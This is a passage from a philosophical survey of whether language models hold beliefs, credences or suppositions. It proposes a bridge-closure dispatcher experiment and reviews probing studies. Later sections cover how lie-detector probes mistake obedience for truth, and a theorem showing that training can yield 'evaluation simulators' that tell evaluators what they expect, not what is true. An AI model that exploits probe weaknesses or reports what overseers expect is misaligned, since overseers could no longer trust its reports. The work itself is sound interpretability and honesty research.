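However, the right answer is always yes, so anything that makes a model repeat the user's words will raise its score. The instruction not to check facts may have raised scores this way without improving the model's grasp of what the user believes. Questions such as "I believe that p. Do I not believe that p?", which Nguyen and Salim suggest for future work, would help to distinguish repetition from an understanding of the user's beliefs.

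When a model gets the user's belief wrong because it can't avoid judging the claim, its own assessment of the claim is affecting its answer even though nobody asked for it. A supposition wouldn't normally do this, so a poor score on attributing beliefs can be modest evidence that the model itself has something like beliefs.

Good scores also need careful interpretation, because a model may get them partly from patterns in language. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories in which a character may or may not know where something is. Only 34 percent of the models were sensitive to what the story implied about the character's knowledge, although larger models did better. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". The size of this bias in people was within the models'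 range, so people could in principle learn it from language statistics alone. But people were more sensitive than the models to what the character knew, which suggests that word patterns don't fully explain human performance.

### From representation to action

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether a chatbot has beliefs into two parts: whether it represents the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong, and argue that language models meet five conditions from philosophical theories. A model's internal states carry information about the world and help cause its behaviour, as experiments on Othello-GPT showed. These states also support sensible reasoning, and their structure can mirror what they represent, as with colours and directions. Finally, they result from a selection process, which is training. Critics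 object that training selects for predicting text, not for representing anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can help a model predict text, since it will predict the words of a physics textbook better if it represents some physics.

They consider the second part undecided. Their original evidence came from games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A version of ChatGPT made higher offers as the proposer when it had already played the responder. This suggests some ability to plan around other players, but that is much less than having a settled set of goals and beliefs.

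The 2026 version of their paper adds coding agents, which are language models with tools such as file systems and code editors. These agents divide a large task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and revise plans that fail. A natural explanation is that the agent believes certain things about the code, wants to satisfy the user and intends to follow its current plan. Agents provide better evidence about belief than question answering does, because their mistakes have consequences. An agent that wrongly takes a function to return a list will write code that fails, and its response to the failure shows whether it can correct the error.

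Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and current training methods may produce only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. The first matters more for desire than for belief, since an employee whose manager sets the task still needs beliefs to carry it out. Whether the second applies depends on the surrounding software. A coding agent can keep notes in a file, as the agents in Smallville did. Even without such notes, it could have occurrent beliefs that last for the session.

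The third complication is harder to answer. A related problem, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat, is that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two possible replies. Each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a session spent playing chess and one spent writing poetry need not agree. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things in pursuit of it. On the second view, unstable answers would indicate insincerity rather than a lack of beliefs. Researchers could test this only if they could identify the model's beliefs independently of what it says.

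Some sensitivity to prompts is compatible with belief, though. A believer should give more weight to Britannica than to an anonymous post, as the models' internal representations did. Sensitivity counts against belief when the change in the prompt provides no evidence, as when a remark about a phone battery made models' probabilities less coherent. Goldstein and Levinstein propose measuring how far models' strategies in games persist when the prompt changes. The same experiment would be a harder test with coding agents, because a long task requires the agent to rely on the same information many times and gives it many chances to act inconsistently.

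## Tests that would separate the three attitudes, and their limits

Belief, credence and supposition lead to different behaviour when a system has to rely on a claim, doubt it or drop it. The table lists the operations each attitude requires and the behaviour to expect from it.

| | Belief that p | Credence of 0.95 in p | Supposition that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations required | Rule out not-p before reasoning starts; keep a lasting record that p is settled; reopen the question on a trigger | Give p a number that fits the numbers for related claims; allow for not-p in every calculation; update the number | Insert p in a temporary context; remove what conflicts with it; keep the results out of real decisions; discharge p and keep the conditional |
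| Use as a premise | No hedge | Averages over p and not-p | No hedge, but only within the hypothetical |
| Many such claims joined together | Stays firm | Confidence falls with each added claim | Stays firm within the hypothetical |
| Higher stakes | Relies on p until a large possible loss reopens the question | Number stays the same, choice changes at a predictable point | Hypothetical answer stays the same, real choices ignore p |
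| Evidence against p | Holds at first, then gives way | Falls in proportion to the evidence | Stands |
| "Drop that assumption" | Remains | Remains | Goes, with everything that rested only on it |
| Unrelated later task | Still uses p | Still uses the number | Doesn't use p |

### One claim in three wordings

No published experiment seems to have taken all these measurements on one claim. The design described here is based on the theories, and nobody has run it.

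A language model works as the dispatcher of a delivery firm. It reads that the bridge is closed on 30 percent of days, that the bridge route takes 10 minutes when it is open and 40 when it is closed, and that the tunnel always takes 20. It then reads one of three sentences:

- "The road authority has closed the bridge today."
- "There is a 95 percent chance that the bridge is closed today."
- "Suppose the bridge is closed today."

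The experimenter takes each measurement in a fresh copy of the conversation up to this point, so that no question influences the answer to another. The wording may not produce the intended attitude. For example, a cautious model might respond to the road authority's announcement with a credence of 0.99 instead of a belief, and the measurements should reveal this.

To test **use as a premise**, the depot manager asks how long a van sent to the bridge will take on average. A believer answers 40 minutes. A model with a credence of 0.95 answers 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 10, or 38.5. A model that is supposing answers 40 while the question is hypothetical, but 19 when the manager asks about the real vans, because its credence in the closure is still 0.3. Existing experiments cover part of this test. Models trained on a false claim often reason from it, and models asked to assume one can sometimes do so.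 But those experiments mostly scored whether the answer fitted the claim, and a high credence could produce the same answer.

**Long conjunctions.** The model now reads the same wording for each of 14 separate roads, and the manager asks whether all 14 are closed. With the 95 percent wording, the model should give a probability of about 0.49, but it could get this by multiplying the numbers in the text. The established wording is more informative. A model that internally gives each closure a credence of 0.99 should be about 87 percent confident that all 14 roads are closed, and only 37 percent confident for a list of 100. A model that has settled each question should stay confident that all the roads are closed, even for the longer list.

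This row is nearly empty. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Freedman and Toni's finding that the credences models state break basic axioms of probability. In Potash's later tests, however, the strongest models came close to obeying one such law. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* adapts Leitgeb's theory to a related question. It sets a model's threshold at the lowest probability among the statements it classifies as that model's beliefs. It then measures how widely a belief stays above the threshold when combined with other statements that the model doesn't reject. This tests how stable one claim is, but not whether confidence falls over a long list of claims.

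**Stakes.** The manager offers a repair job on the bridge that gains 1 point if the bridge is closed and loses L points if it is open. A model with a credence of 0.95 that the bridge is closed should accept only if 0.05 × L is less than 0.95, which means L must be below 19. A model that only supposes the closure should use its real credence of 0.3 and refuse unless L is below about 0.43. A believer may also refuse when the possible loss is very large, so a refusal alone doesn't show that the model has a credence. To tell belief from high credence, the experimenter can multiply both the gain and the loss by 100. If points keep their value, this shouldn't change the choice of a model that acts on its credence, but it may trigger a believer to reopen the question of whether the bridge is closed.

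Most of the evidence in this row concerns credence, and it is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and let models decline to answer. Their stated confidence stayed flat, as a credence should, but they kept answering when that confidence was too low to justify it. On two sets of very difficult questions, their scores fell well below zero. Gemma 27B did better in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). With no instruction about when to abstain, it tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39 percent. When told how confident it had to be, it used both its confidence and the required level, but gave its confidence only about two thirds of the proper weight. Neither experiment compared claims presented as established with claims presented as suppositions.

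**Contrary evidence.** A camera reports a van crossing the bridge, and such a report is ten times as likely if the bridge is open as if it is closed. A credence of 0.95 that the bridge is closed should fall to 0.66 after one report and 0.16 after a second, independent one. A belief that it is closed should survive a weak report but give way to stronger evidence. A supposition that it is closed should stand however many reports arrive, since the model never took it to be true.

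A very high credence can look like a belief here. A model that starts at 0.9999 is still at 0.91 after three reports, then drops to 0.50 after the fourth and 0.09 after the fifth. The experimenter can tell the two apart by converting the answers to log-odds. On that scale, each report should lower a credence by the same amount, while a belief stays level and then collapses.

Imran and colleagues found that models shift their credence in the right direction but not far enough, and *From Evidence to Belief* found that they respond inconsistently to conflicting evidence. For supposition, the closest result concerns another person's belief. Steele and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 80 texts in which a character has a belief about an object's colour and someone then repaints the object. The model changed the belief it attributed to the character in 91 percent of cases when the character saw the repainting,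 and kept the old belief in 84 percent when the character didn't. A supposition resembles the belief of a character who doesn't see the repainting, but nobody seems to have checked whether models keep a supposition in place as evidence against it builds up.

If a model was only supposing that the bridge was closed, then after being told "Drop that assumption," it should stop sending imaginary vans through the tunnel but retain the conclusion that the delivery would take 20 minutes if the bridge were closed. A model that believed the bridge was closed can also comply, by supposing that the bridge is open, so the experimenter also has to check where it sends the real vans.

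The tests must allow "unknown" as an answer. In one logic problem from Park and colleagues, a conclusion was false given a premise that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo, and undecided without it. After the premise was withdrawn, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "unknown". When also instructed to be accurate, it answered "true", on the grounds that nothing was left to contradict the conclusion. Such experiments only partly test supposition, because the premises they withdraw were presented as facts.

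In the carry-over test, the manager later asks for a fuel budget and a notice to customers without mentioning the bridge. The evidence on belief is good because tests of belief depth use tasks of this kind, although mostly on claims that researchers trained into the model. The most important evidence on supposition is missing, since no experiment seems to have asked a model a hypothetical question, then given it real work and checked whether the premise affected that work.

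### Swapping the attitude and keeping the content

A model can produce the behaviour in one of the columns without the operations at the top of it. The design therefore includes an internal test, which uses the same kind of search that found the router:

1. Run the model on "The road authority has closed the bridge today", and separately on "Suppose the ferry is cancelled today".
2. Search for a few directions in activation space that, copied from the ferry run into the bridge run, stop the model from sending real vans through the tunnel.
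3. Keep those directions fixed and take all the other measurements.

If the directions encode the attitude, the model will still reason about the bridge when the manager asks what follows from its closure, but it will drop the closure on request and leave it out of the fuel budget. If it starts to talk about the ferry, the swap has transferred the content. If only the routing changes, the directions control only routing. The experimenter fits the directions to one behaviour because a search that used all the behaviours at once could combine several unrelated components. A second search with the 95 percent wording would test the difference between belief and credence.

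Steele and colleagues ran part of this test with the router that selects Anna's colour or the real one. In one Qwen model, a router found using "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it was not responding to a single word. But they studied beliefs that a text attributes to a character, and measured only which colour the model named.

Their companion study shows why such a test needs strict controls. On a small Qwen model, copying a single random direction changed 58 percent of answers. A direction computed from the difference between the average activations in two contexts did no better, while four directions found by the search changed every answer. The study also separated what a model reports from what it concludes, so a swap might change what the dispatcher says about the bridge without changing where it sends the vans. The model would then have no single component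 for the attitude, and the experimenter would have to look for several.

### Results that could mislead

Chatbots are trained to follow instructions, and "suppose" is an instruction, so a model could keep the closure out of its later work just because it is following the manager's instruction. This may not matter much for supposition, since a person who supposes something on request is also following an instruction. It matters more for belief, because a model told to treat a claim as established might defend it and act on it only because it was told to. The experimenter can instead present the claim in a document, then offer the model a reward that it can get only by acting on what it takes to be true.

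Obedience can also mislead a probe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. They collected 8,916 answers, half from the models' ordinary assistant and half from 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. Most probes separated true answers from false ones well, but a probe could do this by recognising the prompt, because every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one a character's. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt.

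They also built a test in which following the instruction conflicts with giving the correct answer. They ask a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares the correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama, where 0.5 is chance and lower scores mean the probe tends to rank the wrong answers higher.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
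|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The researchers developed the last probe themselves and designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its success with the characters, however, is good evidence that the change helped. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

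A probe for supposition might learn to detect the word "suppose" if every supposed claim in its training data followed that word. The data should therefore include sentences such as "I suppose the bridge is closed", which usually expresses a weak belief, and suppositions introduced by "let" or "imagine". Further training of the model can also make an old probe unreliable. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the truth direction in one layer of Llama turned by about 55 degrees after training on bad medical advice, so the experimenters had to fit a new probe.

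Language models' training text also includes a great deal about belief, probability and supposition, probably including descriptions of tests like these. A model that can explain how a believer should respond to evidence may produce that response from memory, much as many of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested recognised Moore's paradox by name. The experimenter can ask one copy of the model to predict what a dispatcher would do in each condition, then compare the prediction with what another copy does. Agreement would be inconclusive, but a difference would show that the behaviour doesn't simply follow the textbook account. Training a model on text without such discussions would allow a cleaner test, but it would be more expensive.

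### Several sets of attitudes may fit all the evidence

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises a difficulty that goes back to W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson and would remain even if an experimenter avoided all these mistakes. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of a system's behaviour and internal organisation, so a thought log would depend on choices the interpreter had already made.

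For credences and utilities, it is easy to construct such a rival. Take any other probabilities P′ that are positive for every possible state s, and replace the utilities u with

u′(a, s) = u(a, s) · P(s) / P′(s).

Multiplying u′ by P′ gives back P(s) · u(a, s), so every action keeps the same expected utility. The planner with a credence of 0.3 in the closure expects 19 minutes by the bridge and 20 by the tunnel. An interpreter could instead assign the planner a credence of 0.6 and say that it counts each minute as half a minute when the bridge is closed and as 1.75 minutes when it is open. The expected totals are still 19 and 20. New evidence doesn't separate the two interpretations either, because conditionalization multiplies the probabilities in both by the same factors, so they still rank the actions the same way.

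One reply is that the second interpretation is absurd, since nobody has given the planner a reason to value time differently on different days. That is a reasonable ground for rejecting it, but it relies on an assumption about the planner's values that cannot be inferred from its choices. Chalmers offers a better reply. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. For an AI system, researchers can have nearly all the computational facts, including what it would do under conditions that never arise. If the planner stores 0.3, multiplies it by 30 minutes and never computes a weight of 1.75, only the first interpretation describes what it does.

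*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* concludes that researchers must either give up this interpretationist approach or find strict constraints that single out one set of attitudes. Evidence from swaps is this kind of constraint, though it won't settle every case. If a model rules out not-p for the length of a task, one philosopher may say that it believes p, and another that it temporarily has credence 1 in p. If both accept the same account of the mechanism, they will expect the same future behaviour from the model, and no experiment can decide between them.

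### Whether the categories fit the machinery

Patricia and Paul Churchland have argued that belief and desire are crude categories of everyday psychology, which science may have to replace. The objection could be stronger for language models, since nobody designed them around such categories. Some evidence supports it. The directions that Steele and colleagues found for hypotheticals also worked for beliefs, dreams and the past, so the networks seem to use one method for contexts that philosophers treat separately. The networks also seem to divide what philosophers treat as one attitude, since reporting a value and reasoning from it don't always occur together.

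Chalmers accepts that researchers may need new categories, but expects any useful ones to include something like goals and models of the world. He argues that an account of a network's algorithm may predict its actions better, but won't explain why the system acted and may miss what different systems have in common. He also thinks that "belief" covers several related notions, so some disputes over which of them is really belief are only about words.

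Smolin and Wilder make the more modest claim that attributing degrees of belief to models is not just a way of talking, because the description can fail, and it predicted the behaviour of weaker models less well. They add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs, and that models may form beliefs and respond to evidence very differently from people.

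The combined design can test the categories themselves. A model might rely on a claim without hedging, as a believer does, but give it up at the first request and never use it again. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity showed a similar mixture, using the law in calculations but rejecting it when asked to assess it. A few such cases are compatible with the categories, because people have muddled attitudes too. If most claims in most models gave mixed results, researchers would do better to describe the operations separately than to ask which attitude the model has.

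### The impossibility result of 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee that a model will answer honestly. The simpler test of training a model to report its attitudes honestly and then asking it may therefore fail. "Latent" here describes facts that the people asking the questions can't observe. The paper defines an answer as honest if the model assigns no other answer a higher probability, given what it observes.

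Suppose an engineer trains a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, and rewards it when its answer matches the engineer's own judgement. All the code in training is simple enough for the engineer to judge correctly. The model can then earn full reward either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would think. Training may produce either strategy, since both earn the same reward. They give different answers only after training, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a model that uses the second strategy an *evaluation simulator*. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.

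The main theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The reward depends only on the evaluator's best guess, which is always right in training but wrong in at least one situation outside it.
- The training method has no preference between models that perform optimally in all the training situations.
- The model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question asks unambiguously for the value of one of them.
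- The model is never mistaken about what it observes.

The result about learnable mistakes also assumes that the model's answer affects nothing except its reward, and that the best answer depends on how the world is.

The theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, which is much weaker than showing that it is unlikely. Real training methods may well favour one strategy, for instance if reporting the facts is simpler than modelling the engineer. The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour, and developers could use evidence from inside the model as feedback too, as Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work.

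It also concerns a model's best guess, which doesn't reveal its attitude. A model that is 60 percent confident that the bridge is closed and one that fully believes it would both honestly answer "closed". Friedl and colleagues deliberately leave reports of credence aside, because they consider plain assertions conceptually clearer and more relevant to current language models, which mostly make such assertions in conversation. Scoring rules can reward honest reports of credence. If a model's credence is c and it reports r, its expected Brier score is

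c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r²,

which is lowest when r equals c, so a model that wants a good score does best to report its real credence. No such scoring rule exists for the single most probable answer. But computing the score requires knowing whether the claim was true, so this method doesn't reach latent facts either. Nor does the definition of honesty cover suppositions, since a model that answers a what-if question isn't reporting what it takes to be the case.

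The combined design tests a finished model and relies more on its actions than on its reports, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. A similar ambiguity remains, because a model that could predict what the experimenters expected in each condition could behave that way. The swap makes this harder, but the experimenters still have to find the directions using claims whose status they control. To check whether the directions mark the same attitude elsewhere, they could leave whole topics out of the search, use only the activations to predict how the model will treat claims about those topics, and then observe what it does.
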